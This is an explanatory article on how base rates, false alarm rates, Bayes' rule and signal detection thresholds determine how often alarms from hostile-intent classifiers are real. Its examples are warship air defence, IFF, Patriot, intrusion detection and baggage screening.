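# Base rates and false alarms in automated systems that identify hostile intent

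## What a hostile-intent classifier decides and how it can be wrong

A hostile-intent classifier is a system, part machine and usually part human, that judges which of the objects or people its sensors detect are about to attack. Air defences, missile-warning networks and target-finding software are examples. Hostile intent is distinct from a hostile act, which is an attack already under way and is easier to recognise but often too late to stop. Nearly everything the sensors detect is harmless, and this greatly affects how many alarms are false.

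Suppose a warship's radar detects an aircraft 80 kilometres away, flying towards the ship at 250 metres per second. It will be overhead in a little over five minutes. It has not answered the ship's radio query, and nobody on the ship can see it. It could be an airliner on its usual route or a fighter preparing to launch a missile, in which case the crew has less than five minutes to respond. The crew or the ship's software has to classify the track (an object that a sensor system follows over time) as hostile or harmless.

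### Four outcomes and four rates

If the system calls an attacking aircraft hostile, that is a hit. If it calls the attacker harmless, that is a miss, and the ship may be lost. Calling an airliner hostile is a false alarm, which can kill everyone on the airliner if the ship's crew acts on it. Calling an airliner harmless is a correct rejection, which is by far the most common outcome, though few people hear about it.

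Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, counts these outcomes for an invented scanner that looks for explosives in air cargo:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
| Harmless | 500 false alarms | 9,500 correct rejections | 10,000 |
| Total | 590 | 9,510 | 10,100 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are real threats. Here it is 100 of 10,100, or about 1%.
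- The hit rate is the share of real threats that the system flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags: 500 of 10,000, or 5%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real threats: 90 of 590, or about 15%.

In this example, 85% of alarms are false, even though the false alarm rate is 5%. The false alarm rate is the share of the 10,000 harmless items that set off the scanner, while the positive predictive value is the share of the 590 alarms that are correct. Cazares connects the two figures with a developer, who knows which boxes contain explosives and tests how many of them set off the scanner, and an operator, who knows only that the alarm has sounded and wants to know whether to believe it. The base rate depends on the cargo, not the scanner, so at an airport where bombs were rarer, the same scanner would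 still have a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, but an even smaller share of its alarms would be correct.

Boxes are easy to count, but a radar sweeping the sea passes over no definite number of harmless things. Engineers therefore often report false alarms per hour or per square kilometre. They also call this figure the false alarm rate, but it is different from the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, and converting it into that share requires first deciding what a case is. Counting tracks helps, although someone still has to choose whether an airliner that stays on the screen for an hour is one case or sixty.

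### Type, allegiance, intent and permission to fire

"Identifying" the track near the warship can mean determining any of four things: what type of object it is, whose it is, whether it is about to attack, and whether the crew may shoot at it. Recognising the type does not always establish the side, because Russia and Ukraine both fly the Su-27 fighter. Knowing the side does not establish intent either, since an enemy bomber may be on its way home and a hijacked airliner may be about to attack. Even a crew that is right about all of this may not have permission to fire, because rules of engagement (the orders governing when forces may fight) can forbid a shot across a border or at a target beyond visual range.

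*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) divides an engagement by the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system along similar lines. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In his scheme, the radar classifies the object and people add outside information about what it is and whose it is. They then judge whether it is hostile and a valid target. The decision to fire comes last.

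The US doctrine publication *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2017) also sets out separate authorities for labelling a track, preparing weapons against it and firing. A senior commander can delegate the preparation but keep the firing decision, so that a junior command does not widen a war by accident. In self-defence, however, unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to respond to a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent". Judging intent to be hostile then also gives them permission to fire, so there are fewer checks to stop a mistaken judgement from leading to a launch.

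The same doctrine defines identification as determining the "friendly or hostile character" of a contact, which combines allegiance and intent in one label. That may do little harm in a declared war between two air forces, where most enemy aircraft in the area are there to fight. It matters a good deal in crowded airspace short of war. It also matters when someone quotes an accuracy figure, because a system that recognises aircraft types 95% of the time could be much worse at predicting which aircraft will attack.

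### From measurements to a judgement of intent

Rules or people must infer an aircraft's intent from other measurements because no sensor measures it. Radar gives the aircraft's position, and repeated positions give its speed, altitude and heading. Receivers pick up its radar and radio emissions, and its transponder may answer a query.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff prefer positive identification, which rests on physical evidence such as a visual sighting, the aircraft's point of origin, its emissions or its transponder reply. When that evidence is missing, crews can fall back on procedural identification, checking whether the aircraft is following the airspace rules on route, height, heading and time. They assume that an aircraft following the rules is friendly, and may assume that one breaking them is hostile if nothing else identifies it. Crews can therefore mistake a lost pilot or an airliner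 avoiding a storm for an attacker, or mistake an attacker who knows and uses the safe corridor for a friendly aircraft.

Another method, formation assessment, applies one aircraft's label to others that appear to be flying with it. The doctrine calls this "guilt by association" and warns that it raises the risk of both shooting friends and protecting enemies. Commanders may still choose such methods. The Joint Chiefs accept that, under many simultaneous attacks, it may be necessary to label tracks hostile on weaker evidence, at more risk to friendly aircraft, so that no "leaker" reaches its target.

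### How identification friend or foe works

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. The ship's interrogator sends a coded challenge. According to the US Navy training text *Modes Of Operation*, a transponder on the aircraft decodes the challenge and, if it is correct, automatically sends a prearranged reply on a different frequency. In the United States, the two frequencies are commonly 1030 and 1090 megahertz.

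Commercial aircraft also use one of the system's modes, Mode 3, which serves air traffic control around the world, according to RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe*. The controller assigns a code and the pilot sets it by hand. A Mode 3 reply is useful but proves little, since a hostile pilot could set a civilian code. Mode 4 is encrypted and only military users have it. Asia Times reported that its successor, Mode 5, changes its code every few seconds, while Mode 4 did so once a day.

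*Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes Mode 5 as a "cooperative" system, meaning it works only if the other aircraft takes part. A valid encrypted reply is therefore strong evidence of a friend. Silence is only weak evidence of an enemy, because although an enemy aircraft will not answer a military challenge, neither will an airliner, a friendly fighter with a broken transponder or the wrong code loaded, or a small friendly drone that carries no IFF.

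An unanswered military challenge can be weak evidence of hostile intent. Hypothetically, 200 aircraft cross the warship's radar screen in a day: 150 airliners, 49 friendly military aircraft (two with faulty transponders), and one attacker. The challenge goes unanswered 153 times, only once by the attacker. If the crew then clears every airliner by its flight plan and civilian code, three silent aircraft remain, and two of them are friendly.

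Mode 5's designers allowed for the possibility that a silent target is friendly. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* describes a "lethal interrogation", a final query just before weapons release that seeks a reply even from a transponder in standby.

### Written rules and learned classifiers

In a rule-based classifier, people write down the conditions for each label. One example is the identification matrix in US doctrine, a logic tree that sorts each track into a category such as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. An investigator can later find the branch that produced a wrong label. Hawley calls the drawback brittleness. Patriot's algorithms, for example, could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, so operators had to resolve those cases, if they had the time and expertise.

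To build a learned classifier, people supply labelled examples and a training procedure finds a pattern that separates the classes. The pattern can include combinations of speed, climb and turn that no rule-writer would think of, but it depends on the examples.

Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, combine the two approaches for use on a combat aircraft. Three learned classifiers estimate which of eight types a target is, from one-second samples of its velocity, acceleration, altitude, turn rate and radar cross-section (how strongly it reflects radar). The system then checks three hand-written rules: whether the target is getting closer, whether it is pointing at the defending aircraft, and, if it is behind, whether it is flying in broadly the same direction. A decision tree uses these rules and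 a threat level based on type to label the target hostile, suspicious or non-hostile. On simulated flights, the system was right about type 88% of the time and about intent 93% of the time.

The second figure, 93%, measures only how well the system recovers a geometric definition of attack. The simulation counts a stretch of flight as an attack when the target is pointing at the defender and closing on it, and two of the three rules test for those same two things. The figure doesn't show whether a real pilot flying that way would mean any harm. The data also contain 500 flights of each type, so bombers are as common as airliners, which isn't true of any real airspace.

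Bhutia and colleagues found bombers and airliners hard to tell apart, partly because their simulation gives both the same speed range, 75 to 105 metres per second, which is far below an airliner's cruising speed. Their remedy is to let the system answer "bomber or airliner" when the evidence conflicts, because they consider a wrong answer worse for the pilot than an uncertain one. That seems right, but it leaves the decision to the pilot, who has no more time than before.

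### Semi-automatic and automatic operation

The effect of a classifier's mistake also depends on what the system does when nobody intervenes. Hawley describes two modes for Patriot. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, so a moment's inattention can let an attacker through. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the same inattention can lead it to fire on a false alarm.

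The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. In such a war, a track that looked like a missile probably would be one, and commanders would have tolerated a great deal of risk. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more cluttered air, where mistaken labels are more likely. When it entered service in 1984, crews had guidance not to use the automatic mode. That changed because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to take part in each step. Patriot units were using the mode in Iraq in 2003, the year they shot down two friendly aircraft.

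The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) makes the same distinction in more general terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets on its own. It is "operator-supervised" if it is designed to let a person stop the engagement. Writers outside the Pentagon often say that a human is "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon and "on the loop" with an operator-supervised one.

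These categories describe the operator's role more than the machine. The Altius drone, for example, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its users have run it with a person approving each strike, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The definitions may change, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

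A system can automate identification without automating firing. Patriot and Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, can both label tracks without human help. Aegis's limits in identifying aircraft mattered in 1988, when one of those ships shot down an Iranian airliner. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that automatic identification saves work and time in a crowded sky but can also lead to attacks on friends or civilians, or mistakenly shield an enemy. A person who must approve every shot may be relying on a machine's label. How much protection that approval gives depends on whether the person has other evidence and the time to use it.

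### What each kind of evidence can show

Probability theory gives the number of alarms that will be real for a given base rate, hit rate and false alarm rate, but those rates must come from elsewhere. Testers can measure the hit rate and the false alarm rate on known targets, but not the base rate, because they choose the mix of threats and harmless cases. Their targets may also behave more simply than real ones.

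In laboratory experiments, researchers can vary how often an alarm is false and record how people's responses change, which would be irresponsible with a live air-defence battery, but the participants know that no missile is coming. Operating records come from real crews facing the real base rate. They usually list the alarms but omit the harmless cases that passed without one, so researchers can work out how many alarms were false but seldom what share of harmless cases raised an alarm. Accident investigations are the most detailed, sometimes reconstructing what each operator saw and said second by second. But investigators open them because something went wrong, and without a count of the times the same crew and equipment got it right, researchers cannot tell how common the error is.

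## Theory: what an alarm means when threats are rare

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate the share of a classifier's alarms that are real from its hit rate and false alarm rate, but only if we also have a figure for the base rate.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Write P(hostile | alarm) for the probability that a track is hostile, given that it set off an alarm. The probability that a track is hostile and also sets off an alarm is the base rate times the hit rate. Dividing this by the share of all tracks that set off an alarm gives:

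P(hostile | alarm) = P(hostile) × P(alarm | hostile) / P(alarm)

The same reasoning applies to harmless tracks:

P(harmless | alarm) = P(harmless) × P(alarm | harmless) / P(alarm)

Dividing the top line by the bottom one cancels P(alarm) and leaves:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the ratio of hostile to harmless tracks before any alarm, and the posterior odds are the same ratio among the tracks that set one off. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, or how many times more likely a hostile track is to set off an alarm than a harmless one.

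Suppose that 10,000 tracks cross a warship's radar and 10 of them are hostile. The ship's classifier has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2%. On average it flags 9.5 of the hostile tracks and about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 4.5% of its alarms are real. The prior odds that a track is hostile are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of an alarm, 95/2 or 47.5, gives posterior odds of 47.5 to 999, or about 1 to 21.

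The alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability that a track is hostile from 0.1% to 4.5%. The absence of an alarm lowers that probability to about 1 in 20,000.

Catching more attackers hardly changes the share of alarms that are real, which would be only 4.8% even with a perfect hit rate. To make 90% of alarms real, the posterior odds must be 9 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 9 × 999, or 8,991. If the hit rate stays at 95%, the false alarm rate must fall to about 1 in 9,500. The ship's false alarms over the 100 days would then drop from 200 to about one.

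In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) report experiments on a simulated quality-control task. They varied the share of alarms that were real from 10% to 90% by changing the base rate of faults. They also point out that operators can learn from experience how often an alarm is right, but not the alarm system's hit rate and false alarm rate.

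### Rare threats in computer networks and on roads

The best-known application of this argument to security is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which considers software that searches a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare something is when judging what a positive test for it means.

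Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in 10 records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if the software catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of only 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. With a more realistic hit rate of 70%, that share falls to 58%. If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson expected the site's security officer to stop caring about alarms at that rate, though he had no experiments on security staff to draw on.

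He then compared published test results with his target of a 70% hit rate and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. A few detectors came close. Several others had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so between one in ten and one in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. These tests are more than 25 years old and don't show how current software performs, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector.

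Erbacher and colleagues, in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, later re-examined Axelsson's argument and called for researchers to analyse false positives as deeply as true ones. The warship example suggests why this could help. If a single airline route caused 120 of the 200 false alarms and engineers fixed that problem, the share of alarms that were real would more than double, to about 11%.

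Another response is to wait for more signals before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond, because acting on every signal is wasteful when hackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. A network administrator can often wait, but a ship's crew with an aircraft five minutes away has much less time to do so.

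Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied the same reasoning to radars that warn drivers of a crash. They accepted that engineers had developed systems with high hit rates and low false alarm rates, but pointed out that collisions are so rare that the posterior probability of one, given an alarm, can still be quite low. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one in 10,000 close approaches would end in a crash if the driver did nothing. If a radar had a 99% hit rate and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 9% of its warnings would be correct.

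The problem gets worse when a system watches more people or objects but the number of attackers stays the same. Axelsson expected this in computing, because faster machines write more log records while intrusions probably do not increase at the same rate. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives the example of a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one indicator, so they match five on average. Their chance of matching 15 or more is about 1 in 4,400, so the system flags about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. The matches can still look like overwhelming evidence, because the chance of an innocent person matching 15 particular indicators is about 3 in 10³⁵.

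If there were also 10 real targets in that city and the system caught them all, about 4% of the people it flagged would be targets. That is close to the figure for the warship because, although the surveillance system's false alarm rate is almost 90 times lower, the base rate is also about 100 times lower. Pollanen's result depends on the number of targets staying fixed while the population grows. If a navy doubled the area it watched and found twice as many attackers there, the share of alarms that were real would not change.

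### Errors per look, track, hour and engagement

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them, so the same classifier can look excellent or poor depending on what counts as an opportunity. Suppose each of the warship's 10,000 tracks stays on the screen for 30 minutes and the radar sweeps over it every 10 seconds. That is 180 looks per track, or 1.8 million in all. Suppose also that the crew dismisses most of the false alarms and fires at 10 tracks, two of them harmless.

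| Unit | Number in 100 days | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar look | 1,800,000 | 200 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Harmless track | 9,990 | 200 | 1 in 50 |
| Hour | 2,400 | 200 | 1 every 12 hours |
| Alarm | 209 | 200 | about 95% |
| Engagement | 10 | 2 | 1 in 5 |

All five rows describe the same ship over the same period. For 90% of alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be 1 in 9,500 per track, and it is 2%. A manufacturer could still truthfully advertise one false alarm per 9,000 radar looks, which looks close to the requirement only because the unit is different. The base rate, hit rate and false alarm rate must all use the same unit in Bayes' rule.

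Errors per hour help planners work out how many people a command centre needs, but they depend on the amount of traffic. If half as many airliners flew past, the ship would have about half as many false alarms per hour, even with the same classifier. Errors per engagement are closest to what matters to the people on board an airliner. But this rate reflects the crew's corrections as well as the machine's mistakes, and there are usually too few engagements to estimate it well.

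Some detectors have no natural unit to count. Cazares gives the example of a vehicle that searches a road for buried bombs. To count the times it correctly gave no alarm, someone must split the road into sections, which could be ten metres long or one centimetre. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless sections, so shorter sections lower the rate even though the vehicle gives the same alarms.

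Axelsson's remedy is to compare false alarms with the number of intrusions that the defenders expect to detect. A hundred false alarms among 100,000 events is too many if there are only two intrusions to find, even though the rate is just 0.1%. The same comparison would also be useful in air defence, though it requires an estimate of how many attacks to expect.

### Choosing a base rate

That estimate can come from accident statistics for car crashes, but it is much harder to get for attacks, and this is the weakest point in the argument. Axelsson says that his probabilities are subjective and that future work should measure them or derive them from a model.

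The table shows how the share of alarms that are real changes with the figure, for the warship's classifier and for the improved version with a false alarm rate of 1 in 9,500. Both have a 95% hit rate.

| Base rate | False alarm rate of 2% | False alarm rate of 1 in 9,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 47% |

A rough estimate of the base rate is sometimes enough. Most of the original classifier's alarms are false whenever fewer than about 1 track in 50 is hostile, so that conclusion holds whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The hostile share in Iraq in 2003 was far lower than 1 in 50, with about 4,000 friendly objects for every enemy one. Judging whether the improved classifier is good enough requires a better estimate, because the answer changes between the bottom two rows of the table.

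Even with good records, an analyst has to decide which past cases to count, a difficulty known as the reference-class problem. The track approaching the warship belongs to the class of all aircraft in the region over the past ten years, the class of aircraft that flew towards a warship, and the class of aircraft that did so without answering a query during a week of fighting. Each class has its own base rate. The narrower classes resemble the present case more closely but contain fewer examples, and the narrowest may contain none.

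An analyst who narrows the class can also count the same evidence twice. If the classifier already uses an aircraft's heading, taking the base rate only from aircraft flying towards the ship uses the heading once in the prior and again in the alarm. The hit rate and false alarm rate have to come from the narrower class as well. The classifier is probably wrong most often about airliners that fly towards warships without answering, so its 2% false alarm rate across all traffic would be too low for them.

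### Crises and intelligence warnings

Cazares suggests that managers use historical records or intelligence tips to make a rough estimate of the base rate, and notes that it can vary with time and place. Bayes' rule applies to a tip as it does to any other evidence. If a certain kind of tip is 20 times more likely before an attack than at other times, receiving one multiplies the prior odds by 20. The warship's prior odds then rise from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 50, and the probability that an alarm is real rises from 4.5% to about 49%. For that probability to reach 90%, the tip would have to multiply the odds by about 190.

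To estimate the figure of 20, analysts would have to count the tips that came before attacks and the tips that came to nothing, and compare both with how often no tip arrived. Attacks are too rare for this to give a precise answer. An officer who raises the prior in a crisis is usually relying on judgement, and two careful officers could easily differ by a factor of ten.

People can also easily confuse the chance that an attack will happen with the chance that a particular track is the attacker. Suppose intelligence officers put the chance of an attack by a single aircraft today at 50%. About 100 tracks cross the screen each day, so each has a prior probability of 1 in 200 of being the attacker, and an alarm raises that to only 19%. Even if the officers were certain that one aircraft would attack, an alarm would be right only about a third of the time.

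A crisis can raise the false alarm rate as well as the base rate. Airlines may reroute flights through unfamiliar corridors, and more friendly fighters may be flying, some with the wrong codes loaded. A crew that adjusts only the base rate will then trust its alarms too much. The tip and the alarm may also share a source. If both come from the same radio intercept, multiplying their likelihood ratios counts that intercept twice.

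### Adversaries who change the rate

Attacks, unlike car crashes, might become more frequent because people have stopped listening to warnings. An attacker can also choose an hour when the sky is full of airliners, which lowers the base rate of threats among the tracks on the screen and so makes any alarm less believable. Axelsson mentions advice from the security trade, dating from 1948 or earlier, that an intruder should try to get past an alarm during a building's normal working hours, because the guards are then more accustomed to false alarms.

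An attacker can also create false alarms. If a fighter approaches a ship and turns away on 50 separate days, the crew will have an accurate record of 50 threatening approaches that ended harmlessly, which makes the fifty-first look safe. Software that learns a user's normal behaviour has the same weakness. Axelsson notes that an intruder can gradually train it to classify illegitimate activity as normal.

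Attackers can also lower the hit rate by behaving less like the threats the designers had in mind. In the largest test Axelsson reviewed, run for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the software. He expected determined intruders to vary their methods once they could study a commercial product.

Deterrence further complicates the use of past records. A ship with good defences may attract fewer attacks, and then a larger share of its alarms will be false even though the defences work. If the captain responds by requiring more evidence before acting, an attack becomes more likely to succeed, and an enemy who notices may be more willing to try one. The base rate therefore depends partly on the defenders' policy, so last year's figure may stop being valid as soon as they act on it.

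### The first attack

Critics of base-rate reasoning can object that it would prevent defenders from recognizing any new kind of attack. Before the first such attack, the historical rate is zero, and using zero as the prior in Bayes' rule gives a posterior of zero, however strong the evidence.

The true rate of attacks can be above zero even when none has been recorded. If the rate were 3 in 100,000, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no attack in 100,000 tracks, so a clean record of that length cannot rule out a rate that high. The same calculation works for periods of time. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination incidents* describes a system that looks for unusual patterns in emergency calls. The system raised 85 alarms in about 17 months, roughly five a month, and all of them were false. That record is compatible with a true rate of about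 one contamination incident every six months. If incidents were that common and the system caught every one, about 1 alarm in 31 would be real.

Strong enough evidence can also overcome a very small prior. Pollanen gives DNA matching as an example. The chance that an unrelated person matches a standard DNA profile is around 1 in a trillion, so a match is convincing even if the prior probability of guilt was one in a million. An aircraft's speed, heading and radio silence are far weaker evidence of intent. With a prior of 3 in 100,000, about 1 in 700 alarms from the warship's original classifier would be real, compared with about 1 in 5 from the improved version.

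The reply shows that base rates do not make a first attack impossible to recognise, but part of the objection still holds. When nobody has seen a type of attack, testers cannot measure the hit rate for it, so both the likelihood ratio and the prior are guesses. In such cases, showing results for a range of base rates is more honest than giving a single percentage. A low probability does not settle what to do, because the decision also depends on how much harm each error would cause, and a mistaken radio call does far less harm than a mistaken missile launch.

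### Correcting a classifier trained on balanced data

Engineers often train and test classifiers on roughly equal numbers of threats and harmless objects, as Bhutia and colleagues did, because realistic data would contain almost no threats to learn from. A classifier trained this way can produce scores that look like probabilities but are calculated as if the two were equally common.

The correction follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule:

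odds in the field = odds from the classifier × (prior odds in the field / prior odds in training)

With equal numbers of hostile and harmless examples, the prior odds in training are 1 to 1. Suppose the classifier gives a track a 99% chance of being hostile, or odds of 99 to 1. If the true prior odds are 1 to 999, the corrected odds are 99 to 999, a probability of about 9%. For the corrected probability to reach 90%, the classifier's original score would have to be about 99.99%. With more than two classes, engineers multiply each class's score by its share in the field divided by its share in training, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

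Cazares recommends saving money by testing a system on an artificial mix in which half the items are threats, then using the measured hit rate and false alarm rate to recalculate the share of real alarms for a realistic base rate. With the same warship classifier, 98% of alarms would be real in such a test but only 4.5% at sea, where threats are rarer.

This correction assumes that hostile and harmless tracks each look the same in the field as they did in training, and that only their proportions differ. It also assumes that the classifier's scores are accurate for the training mix, so that about 99% of the training tracks scored at 99% were hostile. If attackers imitate airliners, or if real airliners fly in ways that the simulation left out, changing the prior will not correct the likelihood ratio. Axelsson suspected such a problem in the DARPA test. Its organisers varied the attacks between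 training and testing, but he thought they had not varied the ordinary traffic. That would have hidden the false alarms that unfamiliar but harmless activity can cause.

Small balanced tests also cannot establish the low false alarm rates needed when threats are rare. A classifier with no false alarms on 500 harmless flights could still have a true rate of 0.6%, by the same reasoning as for a clean record of attacks. At that rate, the warship would have about 60 false alarms in 100 days, and only 14% of its alarms would be real. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 9,500, testers would need about 28,500 harmless tracks with no false alarms.

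## Theory: where to set the threshold and what further evidence adds

A classifier's hit rate and false alarm rate both depend on its threshold, the amount of evidence at which it classifies a track as hostile. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed attackers. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off and shows how to calculate the best threshold from the base rate and the harm each kind of error causes.

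### Two overlapping distributions

*Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) traces the theory to the military problem of detecting aircraft by radar. Groups at MIT and the University of Michigan developed it at about the same time, and Peterson, Birdsall and Fox published the Michigan version in 1954. Green and Swets's 1966 textbook then helped make it a standard tool in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception. *Statistical Decision Theory* describes how the theory came to cover both human observers and engineered systems.

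The model assumes that a detector reduces its measurements of a track to one score for how hostile the track looks. In the standard version, the scores of harmless and hostile tracks each follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with the same spread, but hostile tracks have a higher average. Sensitivity, or d', is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If d' is 0, the distributions coincide and the score is useless. If d' is 3, a threshold halfway between the averages catches 93% of threats and flags 7% of harmless tracks.

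Analysts can calculate d' from a hit rate and a false alarm rate by converting each into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve and subtracting:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The warship's classifier, with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2%, has a d' of 1.64 + 2.05, or about 3.7. Cazares's cargo scanner has a d' of about 2.9.

Moving the threshold while d' stays the same traces out the ROC curve, which shows every pair of hit rate and false alarm rate that the detector can achieve. McClelland notes that no point on the curve reflects better detection than any other, since the points differ only in how much weight the user gives to each error. The warship's classifier needed a false alarm rate of 1 in 9,500, with the same 95% hit rate, for 90% of its alarms to be real. Engineers could reach that false alarm rate by raising the threshold, but the hit rate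 would fall to about 50%. To keep it at 95%, they would need a d' of about 5.4, which means better sensors or better use of the sensor data.

### The best threshold

When a track's score comes in, the crew can compare the expected result of sounding the alarm with that of staying silent. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the rule that gives the best average result. The crew should sound the alarm if the likelihood ratio of the score is at least β, where p is the base rate and

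β = (1 − p)/p × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

The first factor is the odds against a threat before any evidence. The second compares what is at stake on a harmless track with what is at stake on a hostile one. If scores follow the standard model, with harmless tracks averaging zero, the threshold on the score itself is

c = d'/2 + ln(β)/d'

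Suppose that d' is 3 and one track in 1,000 is hostile. For simplicity, suppose also that correct decisions have a value of zero and the two errors are equally bad. Then β is 999 and c is 1.5 + 6.9/3, or 3.8 standard deviations above the average harmless track. Only about 21% of threats score that high, along with 0.007% of harmless tracks. The table shows what happens as misses become worse relative to false alarms.

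| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | β | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 999 | 21% | 0.007% | 75% |
| 10 times | 100 | 49% | 0.12% | 29% |
| 100 times | 10 | 77% | 1.2% | 6% |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 93% | 6.7% | 1.4% |

Among 10,000 tracks with 10 attackers, the equal-cost threshold misses about eight attackers and raises less than one false alarm. This minimises the total number of errors, at 8.6, but a system that never sounded an alarm would make only 10 and be right 99.9% of the time. The percentage of correct decisions is therefore a poor measure of a detector when threats are rare.

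If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold misses two or three attackers and raises about 117 false alarms. Only about 6% of the alarms are real, but with that weighting, a threshold that made most alarms real would do worse overall.

The rule can also be written as a probability. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) uses this form in a model of a classifier that refers some cases to a person. With correct decisions valued at zero, the person should call a case a threat when its probability of being one exceeds

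cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold probability is 1 in 101, or about 1%. The weakest alarms then have a 1% chance of being real, while the average across all alarms is 6%.

Each possible response to a track has its own consequences and therefore its own threshold, which is much lower for a radio warning than for a missile launch. A ratio of 100 to 1 could be reasonable for alerting an officer but reckless for firing automatically, even with the same classifier score.

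Landy's example is airport baggage screening, where bombs are so rare that the threshold should be higher, but missing one would be so harmful that it should be lower. These two effects add on the score axis. The formula divides both by d', so a more sensitive detector needs a smaller adjustment for each.

Rare threats also make some summaries of the ROC curve misleading. Analysts often report the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. A detector with a d' of 3 has an area of 0.98, yet 94% of its alarms are false in the third row of the table. The area averages performance over all false alarm rates, but an air-defence crew can tolerate only the very low rates at the far left of the curve. Two detectors with the same area can perform very differently at those rates.

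### Who sets the costs

The statisticians Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared the trade-off between a test's two kinds of error to the one a court faces. They wrote that whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views. Mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

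In air defence, the investigator is usually on the side that suffers from misses, while false alarms harm airline passengers, who have no say in the threshold. Suppose that a miss kills 50 sailors on average and a false alarm kills 200 passengers. If every life counts equally, a false alarm does four times as much harm as a miss. With a d' of 3 and one threat per 1,000 tracks, a system set to the best threshold then catches about 10% of attackers and flags one harmless track in 100,000.

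If the defender instead gives a passenger's life one-hundredth of the weight of a sailor's, a miss becomes 25 times as bad as a false alarm. At the best threshold, the system then catches 61% of attackers but flags one harmless track in 315. The risk to each airliner is about 300 times higher, even though the radar, the traffic and the enemy are the same. Both calculations leave out the wider war that either error could start.

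An operator who expects a court martial for a miss and a sympathetic inquiry for a false alarm has different payoffs from the public. McClelland describes a similar pressure on terrorism analysts, who learned that missing an attack brings far more blame than raising many false alarms. Signal detection models usually assume that the operator and the overall system have the same payoffs, as *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) does explicitly.

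McClelland also suggests that a recent disaster can shift the threshold. In May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the aircraft but had not judged it hostile. McClelland thinks the attack probably made other American commanders in the Persian Gulf more willing to risk false alarms by the time the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988. This is plausible, because experiments show that people change their thresholds when the costs change, but two incidents on different ships cannot show that these commanders did so.

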